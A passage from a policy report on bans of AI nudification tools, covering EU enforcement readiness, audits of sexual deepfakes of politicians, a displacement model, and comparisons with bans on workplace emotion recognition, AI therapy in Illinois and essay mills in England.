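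Authorities can reach a provider of this size without an intermediary, because it has a known address and assets. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok, but they did so ten months after the international uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Intermediaries can act within days, as the supplier of MrDeepFakes did, so their pressure could still be useful while a court case is pending.

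Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no customers, advertising, app store or payments. The only intermediaries left are the platforms that supply the model and any adapters, and the communities that explain how to use them. Their help matters most to beginners. MrDeepFakes provided technical support for a popular face-swap program, whose download page linked to the site, so when the site closed, users lost technical help as well as videos. But other forums offer similar help, and models that one platform bans can reappear on another.

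After the download, none of these companies can do anything about what the person makes. They may be able to act again if that person posts the picture on a social network or starts selling it.

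## Have the bans reduced the abuse so far?

The EU ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced the abuse. The evidence on older national laws is discouraging but weak. Researchers have counted nudify sites that people can still open and politicians whose names lead to sexual deepfakes. These counts are useful starting points, but they don't measure how many images people make.

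### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites would open in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million.

In the tests described earlier, none of the ten sites rejected an AI-generated photo because of its content, and six returned a nude result for free. The sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites.

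The threat of a ban had evidently not persuaded most of the biggest operators to leave. They had plenty of notice, since EU negotiators agreed on the ban in May and, as Köver notes, companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. Operators could have blocked visitors from the EU and kept their other customers, but nine of the ten did not block visitors from two of the EU's largest countries.

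But on the first morning operators faced only the threat of a fine. An authority has to investigate before it can fine anyone, so the test can't show how well enforcement will work. The tenth site may have failed to open because of the ban or a technical fault. A list of the most visited sites also tends to leave out operators who obeyed early, because a site that closed over the summer would have lost its visitors and its place in the top ten. Such a list can't show whether providers of general-purpose models had strengthened their safeguards before the deadline.

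The October traffic is a baseline for judging the ban later, but comparing it with older figures doesn't reveal a trend. Indicator put ten leading sites at just over 10 million visits in October 2025, while ISD put the ten busiest on its own list at about 54 million a month last winter. The newer figure is nearly four times Indicator's but about 30% below ISD's. ISD's list included face-swap and general editing tools, so the difference probably has more to do with which sites each group chose than with a change in traffic.

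### Two audits of politicians

Traffic figures don't show how many people appear in the images. Researchers who want to count them need a list of people to look for, and every parliament publishes a list of its members. The Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation has used these lists for two audits.

For *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Shultz searched Google in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries, about 94% of those sitting in lower or single chambers. He limited the searches to 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photos of women. He sorted the results by what they pointed to and downloaded no images. As a check, he also searched for 100 invented names. Seven matched real adult performers, and the rest returned nothing.

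The searches linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one in 14 women and fewer than one in 400 men. After adjusting for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, Shultz found that a woman's odds were 33 times a man's. Women who were current or former ministers or party leaders faced a higher risk than their junior colleagues. For eight of the nine men, the searches found only leftover results that no longer led to the material.

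Shultz and colleagues repeated the exercise in late September for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), this time on 200 websites. They linked four men and 46 women, roughly one in six of the female MEPs, to such material. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that a few days later the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, gave a figure of 60 members. She may have used a different count.

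The second audit found these kinds of material, and one MEP can appear in several rows:

| What the search led to | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A page linking the MEP's portrait or biography to an AI tool | 22 |
| Another live page about the MEP, or a request for images | 11 |
| A leftover search result without findable content | 37 |
| A leftover result from a website that authorities had removed | 26 |

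The share of women affected was much higher than in the first audit, but this doesn't mean the abuse had grown since July. The second audit looked at MEPs, a different group of politicians, and covered 40 more websites.

The headline figure of 50 MEPs also covers much more than fake sexual images that are still online. Only eight MEPs, all women, appeared in one, while leftover search results affected 46. Some of these results came from a site that US authorities had seized in June, and its pages still appeared in Google's results for ten MEPs nearly four months later. An audit that counts such results will keep recording exposure long after the authorities have removed the images. Counting only live images avoids this problem, but eight people are too few to show a trend, since a fall to five in a later audit could easily be due to chance.

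The pages that link a politician to an AI tool may be the most useful for judging the EU ban, because those links should stop working if authorities close the tools. The September audit found such pages for 22 MEPs. Checking the links in a year would show how many still lead to a working service.

Both audits miss images that people keep to themselves or share in private chats, and any page that Google hasn't indexed under the politician's name. They are probably of little use for judging how often pupils pass around fakes of a classmate by phone. The abuse of politicians still matters in its own right, because it can push women out of public life. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the German organisation HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence considered giving up political work completely.

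### Countries that already had deepfake laws

In the national audit, countries with laws specifically against deepfakes did not have lower exposure than the others. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement rather than to the policy itself. He may be right, but his data would look the same if the laws couldn't work even when enforced.

The comparison can't rule out that the laws helped, either. The audit counted material that was online in July 2026, whatever its age, while a new law mainly affects what people post afterwards. Italy's offence of spreading deepfakes dates from October 2025. Suppose 100 images of Italian politicians were online then and people would normally have added 20 a year. If the law halved that rate, about 107 images would have been online nine months later instead of 115. With 147 affected politicians spread over the whole EU, an audit would be very unlikely to detect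 a difference that small.

The person who makes an image may also live in a different country from the politician shown. An Italian law is hard to enforce against a man in Canada who makes fakes of an Italian minister. Countries may be more likely to pass a law after a scandal, so those with the worst problem could legislate first. Such a country could still have more abuse than its neighbours even if its law had reduced it.

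These laws also differ from the new bans on tools. The Italian offence applies to the person who spreads an image, and the authorities act only if the victim complains. According to Shultz, French, Australian and American law take the same basic approach, in which someone reports an image, a platform removes it and the authorities sometimes prosecute. So we would learn little about the effects of banning a tool even from a perfect study of these laws.

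### Are the authorities ready?

Most EU countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. In March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, counted nine countries with both kinds of authority that the Act requires, 12 with only partial arrangements and six with none. A week before the ban took effect, only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked an authority to enforce it, according to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), a press release from Green MEPs.

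Belgium expects its telecoms regulator to take the main role and has set money aside for the work. But parliament has not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for the vote, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports.

Nine sites opened on the first day in Germany and Italy, even though both countries had an authority responsible for enforcement. Italy gave the job to its cybersecurity agency in a law that took effect in October 2025. Germany's Federal Network Agency has had it since the summer, and Köver reports that it received more than 40 new posts. But the agency also supervises other parts of the AI Act and several other digital laws, so those employees have far more to do than pursue nudify sites. In *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, Moraht (2026) reported in August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital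 services and platforms, although the gap between its staff and its calculated needs had become enormous.

The law allows market surveillance authorities to demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order it to correct problems, and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The Commission has opened a complaint tool, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises, and most nudify sites fall to national authorities. Austria does not yet have an authority to receive such complaints, although a woman there can go to court over a nudify site.

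Complaints are also a poor way to find these tools, because a victim usually sees only the finished picture, if she sees it at all, and can't tell which site made it. In a November letter that the Austrian Green Lena Schilling helped initiate, 81 MEPs therefore asked the Commission to start investigating on the first day instead of waiting for complaints. They also asked it to take legal action against countries without an authority.

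### Offshore operators and consent boxes

Even a well-staffed authority has to find an operator before it can question them. Shultz and colleagues describe the websites in their second audit as small and often based outside the EU. European data protection law already requires many foreign operators to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce this. They will probably have the same problem with the AI Act. An authority may have the power to demand source code, but an anonymous operator can ignore its letters, so it has to turn to the hosts, payment firms and other companies that serve the site.

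Operators who do answer will probably point to their consent boxes, although Gibson and colleagues found no site that verified consent.

Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, pointed out during the negotiations that a ban limited to non-consensual images requires a way to verify consent. They accepted that no safeguard can prevent every such image, but they wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims. An operator that relied on a consent box would struggle to provide that explanation.

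### What displacement does to the result

If authorities do start closing nudify sites, some users will give up and others will find another tool. A simple formula gives the overall effect:

Net reduction = *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*)

Here *s* is the share of all abusive images that people make with tools covered by the ban, *c* is the share of that supply that enforcement removes, and *d* is the share of affected users who switch to other tools. The formula assumes that users make equal numbers of images and that those who switch make as many as before.

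With invented values of 0.7 for *s*, 0.6 for *c* and 0.5 for *d*, the reduction is 21%. Of every 100 images, 70 are made with covered tools. Enforcement removes the tools used for 42 of these, but users make 21 of the 42 with other tools, so 21 are never made.

The value of *s* depends on the law as well as on users' habits. It is higher under the EU ban than it would be under a ban limited to nudify services, because the EU ban can also cover a chatbot such as Grok if the images are explicit enough.

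The first-day test suggests that *c* started close to zero. If the one site that didn't open had closed because of the ban and had supplied a tenth of the images from all covered tools, the net reduction would be 3.5%, with the other values unchanged.

In practice, *c* and *d* affect each other. When one site closes and nine similar ones stay open, nearly all its users can switch within minutes. If *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, the reduction is only 0.7%. If authorities close nearly all the sites, users have to change to a different kind of tool, and more of them may stop. If *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, the reduction is 31.5%. In these examples, removing nine times as much supply prevents 45 times as many images. A few closures could therefore achieve almost nothing even if a thorough campaign would work well.

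General-purpose models raise *d* because they make switching easier. Imagine 100 people who lose their usual nudify site. Thirty give up at once, 50 will try another website but won't install anything, and 20 are willing to run a model at home. If every hosted tool refuses their requests, only the last 20 continue. If a free image editor complies with a plain request, 70 do. The table keeps *s* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.6:

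| What the users find | *d* | Change in abusive images |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted tools refuse, so only home users continue | 0.2 | 34% fewer |
| A free hosted editor complies | 0.7 | 13% fewer |
| A free hosted editor complies, and those who switch make twice as many images | 0.7 | 17% more |

In the last row, the number of images people make is no longer fixed. Someone who used to pay for every image might well make more with a free editor, and the ban could then increase the total. These numbers are invented, but seven such editors did comply with AI Forensics' request. Köver adds that people can get around the blocks that OpenAI and Google use. The same action against nudify sites will therefore prevent more images if general-purpose tools refuse these requests.

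### Evidence of displacement

Activity continued elsewhere after MrDeepFakes, a site that published sexual deepfakes, closed. This is a reason to doubt that *d* is small among people who share this material, but the study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doesn't give a value for *d*.

Shultz thinks that closing and seizing several large sites drove deepfake production "into the shadows". He cites the research group Open Measures, which found that daily activity on a 4chan board for deepfake requests nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. Users moving from the closed sites could explain the increase, but so could better tools or growing demand.

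The results of the Manhattan seizures in September are more encouraging. Shortly before Shultz published the national audit, prosecutors seized eight of the websites where he had found material, so visitors could no longer see the images there. This ended the exposure of 19 of the 147 affected parliamentarians, about 13%. But the figure doesn't show whether the same images later appeared on other sites, or whether anyone stopped making new ones. Google still returned results from the seized websites for ten MEPs at the end of September.

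Regular members of a deepfake forum have a reason to look for a new one if theirs closes, but someone who tried a free nudify site once out of curiosity may not bother to find another. The value of *d* for nudify sites could therefore be lower than the evidence from publishing sites suggests.

### A study that could settle the matter

Researchers could learn most if countries blocked the same group of nudify sites at different times, in a random order. Countries still waiting for their block would provide a comparison. If visits fell by 40% in countries with the block and by 10% in the others over the same months, the block would have prevented about a third of the visits that would otherwise have happened. Researchers would have to count visits to replacement addresses and allow for people who disguise which country they are in.

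Closing half the sites at random would be a worse experiment. If 60 sites had 100 visits each and authorities closed 30, half of the closed sites' visitors might move to the other 30, which would then have 150 visits each. Comparing closed sites with open ones would greatly overstate the effect, because total visits would have fallen only from 6,000 to 4,500, or by 25%.

Researchers still could not tell from visits alone who had moved to a chatbot or a model on their own computer. Hosted providers could report how many undressing requests they refused and fulfilled each week in each country. For other tools, researchers could recruit volunteers who let them record site visits and software installations. If 1% of 50,000 volunteers used nudify sites, researchers could follow those 500 people before and after a block and estimate *d*, the share who switch, to within about four percentage points.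 Volunteers may behave more cautiously than other people, so the true share could be higher.

The study would also need to measure harm to victims. Researchers could survey pupils and adults anonymously every six months, asking whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them. Many victims never find out, so the survey would miss a lot of abuse, but it could still detect a change if the share who find out stayed about the same. If visits to blocked sites fell sharply but just as many people reported new fakes, users would most likely have found other tools.

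## What happened with other banned uses that general-purpose models can perform?

Lawmakers have also restricted emotion recognition at work, therapy by AI and essay-writing services. General-purpose models can do some version of all three, so these laws face the same difficulty as bans on nudify services. They look easiest to enforce against an organisation that an authority can visit, such as an employer or a school, and much harder to enforce against a person who asks a chatbot for help in private.

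### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. The examples in *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and a system that monitors students' attention.

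According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, legislators banned such systems mainly because they doubted the science behind them and thought workers and students were in too weak a position to object.

The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, published two days after the ban took effect, it does not cover emotions inferred from written text. A manager could therefore paste a team's messages into a chatbot and ask who seems unhappy without breaking this ban, though data protection law might still apply. Before general-purpose models, that would have taken a specialised product or a lot of reading.

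The ban also doesn't cover customers' emotions. A call centre may analyse how angry its callers sound but not its staff, even though both voices are on the same recording. The guidelines allow this if the company has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track its employees.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow and doesn't cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout. Job interviews and university admissions count as part of work and education, so recruiters can't use these systems on applicants either.

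The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings and can also comment on the speakers' moods. Nearly every general-purpose model that accepts pictures or sound can likewise infer emotions as a secondary function.

### The provider and the employer

The guidelines apply the older bans to general-purpose systems, even though Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't mention such systems. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that a provider should not release a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. Providers of general-purpose systems should build in safeguards, forbid the prohibited practices in their terms, and give customers instructions on human oversight.

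The duty continues after release. If a provider learns that a customer is misusing its system, for instance because the system runs on the provider's platform, the provider should take appropriate measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Providers don't have to watch everything their customers do.

An employer is responsible for how it uses the system, including misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how people use it. Individual employees who follow company procedures are not deployers.

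If a call centre's managers follow company instructions to upload recordings to a general chatbot every week and ask which agents sounded irritated, the company breaks the ban, not the managers. The chatbot's provider is in a fairly good legal position if it forbids this use and has reasonable safeguards, but a much worse one if it sells the chatbot to call centres with a button for rating agents' moods.

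"Reasonably likely" is hard to apply to a product with many customers. If one business in 10,000 used a chatbot to rate its staff's emotions, any particular customer would be very unlikely to do so, but a provider with 100,000 business customers could expect ten offenders. The guidelines are also not binding, but the 2026 ban on sexual images puts a comparable duty in the law itself, which gives an authority a firmer basis for a case against a general-purpose provider.

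An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid the provider's safeguards, but the ban still applies. The guidelines treat in-house development and deployment as putting a system into service, and the exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines give each duty to whoever in the supply chain is best placed to prevent the harm. When an employer runs the model itself, that can only be the employer.

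### Can current models read faces and voices?

General-purpose models can recognize emotions in faces at least well enough that an employer might be tempted to use them. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven small open-weight models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7.

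The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings three points apart count nine times as heavily as ratings one point apart.

The benchmark that supplied the portraits reported that general models were on average no better than guessing. But its main prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with another that included worked examples and didn't fix the number of emotions.

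Hallmen and colleagues instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and recorded how probable the model considered the answer "yes". The table gives the results for the five emotions on which the experts agreed most:

| Compared with an individual expert | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The eleven models, from written ratings | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| The eleven models, from probabilities | 0.553 |
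| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

All eleven models matched an individual expert more closely than a second expert did, though only one beat the average of three experts. The models are small enough for a company to run itself and needed no extra training.

The five emotions included anger, which call centres might want to track, but not interest, which a school might want to track. The four psychologists' ratings of interest agreed slightly less than chance would produce, so a school has no good standard for checking a machine's answer about whether a face shows interest.

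The experts also rated what each face seemed to express, not what anyone felt, since the people in the portraits don't exist. A model that agrees with observers may still be wrong about how a real employee feels if that person is tired, ill or just has a stern face. On real photographs of posed expressions, the yes-or-no method improved the models' results only slightly, and not for every model. This result therefore weakens the legislators' doubts about the science less than one might expect.

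Other tests have produced middling scores. In *EmoS* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 recognised 61% of emotions correctly without special training. Fine-tuning raised another model, Qwen-3, from 58% to 70% accuracy, so an employer that trains a model could get noticeably better results than one that just asks a chatbot.

Sound helps when a camera doesn't show the face clearly, and a call centre already has recordings of its staff's voices. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on recordings with degraded faces or voices, and the best had an F1 score of about 47 out of 100. When the facial detail was poor, removing the sound lowered that model's score from about 50 to 37.

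OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored below 25% in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 60%. The researchers attribute most of the errors to blurry pictures from which the models couldn't extract enough detail. A model that refused to judge people's emotions would also get a low score, so it's impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a model was unable to do the task or refused to do it.

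These benchmarks measure ability and don't test whether a hosted model would refuse an employer who asked it to rate staff. It is hard to see how the model could tell that the user was an employer, because a photograph of a frowning man looks the same whether it comes from his manager or from a blind friend who wants to know how he took the news. A provider could refuse every question about a person's expression, but that would also block the friend's question, which is lawful and useful.

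### Enforcement against employers

About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action over the AI Act's prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency reported completing its first inspections for such practices, in telemarketing and other fields (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing firms are sensible places to look for emotion recognition because they record large numbers of calls, but the AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people are at least as relevant to selling by phone.

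An older Hungarian case shows that an authority can stop an employer from using emotion recognition. In 2022 the country's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection law by using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions from their voices, and ordered it to stop. The bank was a licensed business with a known address and records of what its software did, and the authority didn't need the AI Act to take action against it.

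Bodies that already deal with workplaces could also enforce the ban. Ireland's draft law would give this job to its Workplace Relations Commission. Paul, Weiss says that people affected by a prohibited practice can also ask a national court for an injunction, though the Act gives them no express right to damages. An employee has to know about the monitoring before she can act, and a manager uploading a few recordings to a chatbot is much harder to notice than a company installing cameras.

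### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois restricted AI therapy on 1 August 2025, with immediate effect. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) links the law partly to news stories about therapy chatbots giving people inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) likens the law to efforts in Utah, Colorado and elsewhere.

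Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have been through similar problems, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

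An app marketed as an AI therapist clearly breaks this rule. One marketed as a wellness coach is harder to classify. Its maker would claim the self-help exemption, but a program that discusses one person's depression every evening is not much like a book or a leaflet. The definition of therapy also depends on the service's purpose, so changing the app's name may not be enough.

A general chatbot is an even harder case. It will usually answer a message about a panic attack with sympathy and suggestions, which plausibly improve the user's mental health. But its provider supplies it for many purposes and can say that it doesn't offer therapy. That is a good defence if the Act tests for purpose, as the phrase "provided to" suggests. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's foreseeable-outcome test, and it doesn't list safeguards that a general-purpose provider should install.

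The rules for licensed therapists are much stricter. They may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, for keeping records, and for analysing anonymised data. If they record or transcribe a session for these purposes, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions, or take part in therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress.

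The ban falls most heavily on the version of AI support with the most professional oversight. A psychologist who set up a chatbot to support her clients between appointments, and read every conversation, would break the law. The same clients could instead use a general chatbot that no psychologist supervises, and its provider would probably not be breaking the law. Defenders of the ban could reply that a therapist's involvement would lead clients to trust the chatbot more than they should.

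IDFPR, Illinois's professional regulator, can investigate suspected violations and impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each one (IDFPR, 2025). The Act requires a hearing first and ties the amount to the degree of harm, but it doesn't define what counts as one violation. If offering an app in Illinois is one violation, $10,000 is a small cost for a company of any size. A company with 1,000 customers could be fined up to $10 million if each customer is a separate violation, which could close a start-up.

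Besides risking a fine, a specialist company creates evidence against itself if it advertises in Illinois as a therapy service, and loses its main selling point if it doesn't. A general-purpose provider loses nothing by leaving therapy out of its advertising, since people who already use its chatbot for recipes and emails don't need an ad to find it.

Refusal is also a much less attractive safeguard for therapy than for requests to undress a colleague in a picture. A provider can train a chatbot not to claim to be a therapist, and to suggest a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. But if the chatbot ended every conversation about sadness, some people would have nobody to talk to at the time. A user who is wrongly refused an image only goes without a picture, while wrongly refusing to talk to someone in distress, or answering them badly, could do much more harm.

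To find out whether the Illinois law changed anything, researchers would have to ask people in Illinois and in similar states without such a law where they go for support, both before and after August 2025. Counting the therapy apps on sale would not be enough, because people who lost a specialist app may have taken the same problems to a general chatbot.

### Essays to order

England banned essay mills, businesses that write students' assignments for money, through the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*. The Act became law on 28 April 2022, after what QAA (2022), the universities' quality agency, describes as years of campaigning. Seven months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do the same work for free.

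The Act created two criminal offences. *New "cheating" offences for post-16 education* (Mills & Reeve, 2022) summarises them as providing or arranging such a service commercially and advertising it to students. The service means completing all or part of an assignment so that nobody could reasonably consider it the student's own work. Supplying material that the student could use in the assignment also counts, if the supplier prepared it in connection with that assignment. Both offences are aimed at the business, while the university deals with students who buy essays.

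A chatbot fits parts of this definition well. A student on a paid subscription pastes in the question, and the chatbot prepares an essay in connection with it. But liability under the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* also depends on whether the supplier knows that the student would or might use the material, that she had to do the assignment personally, and that the help was not permitted. An essay mill knows all this because its business is selling such help. A chatbot provider knows that students use its product to cheat, but usually doesn't know that a particular user is one of them.

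A request with an essay title, a word limit and a marking scheme is probably homework, but a teacher who wants a model answer would type the same thing, and so would a student whose tutor allows AI for a first draft. A student can also ask for an outline, then each paragraph, then a better conclusion, so that no single message looks like a request for a whole essay. The chatbot could ask whether the work is assessed, but the student could falsely say no.

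Essay mills already used such answers. The Act has a specific provision on standard contract terms in which the customer agrees not to use the material in the assignment. These terms serve much the same purpose as the consent boxes on nudify sites, since both let a seller record an assurance that it has good reason to disbelieve.

Supporters of the essay mill ban did not expect many prosecutions. Before it became law, Tom Yates of the Quality Assurance Agency told Times Higher Education that the ban would be valuable because it would stop the companies from advertising in England and remove the excuse that buying an essay was legal. By that standard, the number of convictions is a poor test of the Act. The government also sought help from internet platforms. Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022) records that the skills minister, Alex Burghart, wrote to them in April 2022 to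 ask for help in removing the advertisements.

ChatGPT made the Act's effect very difficult to isolate. If essay mills lost customers after 2022, the ban may have scared students away, or students may have switched to a free chatbot. Scotland could serve as a comparison, because chatbots arrived there at the same time but the Act covers only students at English institutions. If the use of essay mills fell by 60% in England and 50% in Scotland, for example, most of the fall in England probably had other causes. The comparison would miss some of the ban's effect if sellers stopped advertising throughout the UK to be safe.

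The excuse that Yates wanted to remove has also changed. Although a student who pays a stranger for an essay now knows that the seller is committing a crime, one who gets an essay from a chatbot is using a lawful product that her university may recommend for other tasks. She can no longer tell clearly from the criminal law what is wrong with getting an essay this way.

### What sexual imagery has in common with these cases

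Four features largely determine how much a ban can do when general-purpose models offer a substitute. The entries below are judgements about the typical case:

| Feature | Emotion recognition | AI therapy | Essay services | Sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the offender an identifiable organisation? | Yes, an employer or school | Usually, for a branded app | Sometimes | Large providers are, most nudify operators and home users are not |
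| Does the harm lie in the output or its use? | Mostly its use | Mostly the output | Its use | The output, and sharing adds to it |
| Does a general-purpose provider have reason to refuse? | Little | To refuse some answers, but not the conversation | Little | Strong |
| Does the request reveal the purpose? | Rarely | Often | Partly | Usually, except for consent |

Of the other banned uses, sexual imagery has the least in common with emotion recognition. Employers are the natural target of the emotion recognition ban because they have premises, staff who can complain and a reputation to protect. A nudify operator may have none of these, and is more like an essay seller who works under a trading name from another country, where an English court can do little.

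The position is better on the other three features. A sexual image of a child is unlawful in many countries regardless of how it is used, and a fake nude of a real adult who didn't agree to it is an intrusion even if its maker never shares it. Checking a model's output can therefore catch most of the problem. The same check would be useless against cheating, because a cheat's essay may be identical to a teacher's model answer, and only handing it in is dishonest.

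A user who uploads a photo of a clothed woman and asks for a nude also gives the provider an unusual amount of information. The provider knows nearly everything it needs to except whether she consented, just as it can't tell from a photo of a frowning man whether he works for the user. But few people who ask to undress someone in a photo are likely to have that person's explicit consent, so a rule against complying would mainly affect abusers. A rule against answering questions about facial expressions would mainly affect innocent users, since most people who ask them presumably aren't rating employees.

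A provider also loses little by refusing to undress people in images. A chatbot that wouldn't write essays or talk about sadness would be a much worse product for many customers, whereas one that won't undress people is about as useful for nearly everything else. Grok's record in January 2026 shows that a company can still see an advantage in allowing it. But most large providers already refuse plain requests of this kind, while they don't generally refuse to write essays for university students.

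The people harmed also differ in their motive to report violations. The student wants the essay and the lonely user wants the conversation, so neither has much reason to report the provider. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself has strong reason to report it, as does a worker who learns that software has been scoring her voice.

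## Should the law target the tool, the model, the intermediary or the user?

Legislators can target more than one of these, as the EU ban already does. But people who know the ban well disagree about its target. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate it for the European Parliament, said that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" and that the EU was therefore "going against the technology itself" (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*). Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the ban concerned a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself" (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

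Both are partly right, since the ban covers products made to undress people and also general systems that lack adequate safeguards. The dispute is over how much responsibility each party should bear.

### The tool

In February 2026, seven child-protection organisations, including the IWF and the American clearing house NCMEC, called on governments to ban nudifying tools within two years. More than 100 organisations and individuals supported the call. IWF's *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026) gives their main reason: "There is no positive use case for these tools." If that is right, legislators don't have to weigh the harm against any benefit, as they would with an ordinary photo editor.

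The Parliament's negotiators stressed how easy the tools are to use. In Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026), the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak describes "easy access to committing sexual crimes within two clicks". Ease of use matters most for casual offenders, and the child-protection groups point out that the people who make the images of children are often children themselves.

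A ban on supply also lets an authority act before anyone has uploaded a photo, whereas a law against making or sharing images applies only once someone has made one. Michael McNamara, who led the negotiations for the Parliament's civil liberties committee, said people had seen "a lacuna in the law". The British Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, similarly said the offence of supplying such tools meant "targeting the problem at its source", according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*.

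Critics reply that closing a website doesn't remove the source of the problem, because its operator can usually open another one with the same model. Ding and colleagues call this a game of whack-a-mole, in which authorities remove one image, model or app and another soon replaces it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Position* that AI systems that write code could automatically build nudifying software even if ready-made apps are illegal, though they had not yet seen signs of offenders doing this.

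The claim that the tools have no good use also gets harder to defend as a ban widens. It is true, or nearly true, of a site that sells fake nudes of strangers. But the child-protection groups also want to ban clothing removal as a function, which a surgeon or a painter might use with the consent of the person pictured.

Supporters can accept most of this, because few of them want the law to cover only nudify sites. The child-protection groups also asked for services to be required to prevent users from generating sexual images. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) welcomed the EU ban's coverage of systems that weren't designed to make such images but lack safeguards against it. It called the agreement only half the work, with enforcement still to come.

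### The model

Kale and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, would give priority to open models. They write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models optimised for making CSAM, derive from open-source models. If that is right, a safeguard in one widely used model could affect many sites and home users at once. They want legislators to:

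- create liability for intentionally developing or distributing models built to make CSAM or to undress children in pictures
- require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM
- require an assessment of risks to children before an AI system is deployed
- have regulators examine how model-sharing platforms, search engines and app stores stop harmful models and services from spreading

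The first proposal is the least controversial, since it covers only people who build or supply a model for abuse. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't force developers to filter anything, but it would let customers and regulators see which developers had tried to. The risk assessment is the most demanding for general-purpose developers, particularly because in many countries they can't legally run the most relevant test.

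Model-sharing platforms could also block files that others have identified as harmful. Some do this with a shared list of digital fingerprints. As Kale and colleagues explain, an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so an uploader can get past the list by changing the file slightly. Cui and colleagues suggest that platforms look for suspicious names and descriptions, which they can do without running the model. That would catch careless uploaders, but not those who have learned to use generic names. Cui and colleagues themselves consider safeguards by developers and platforms "far from sufficient".

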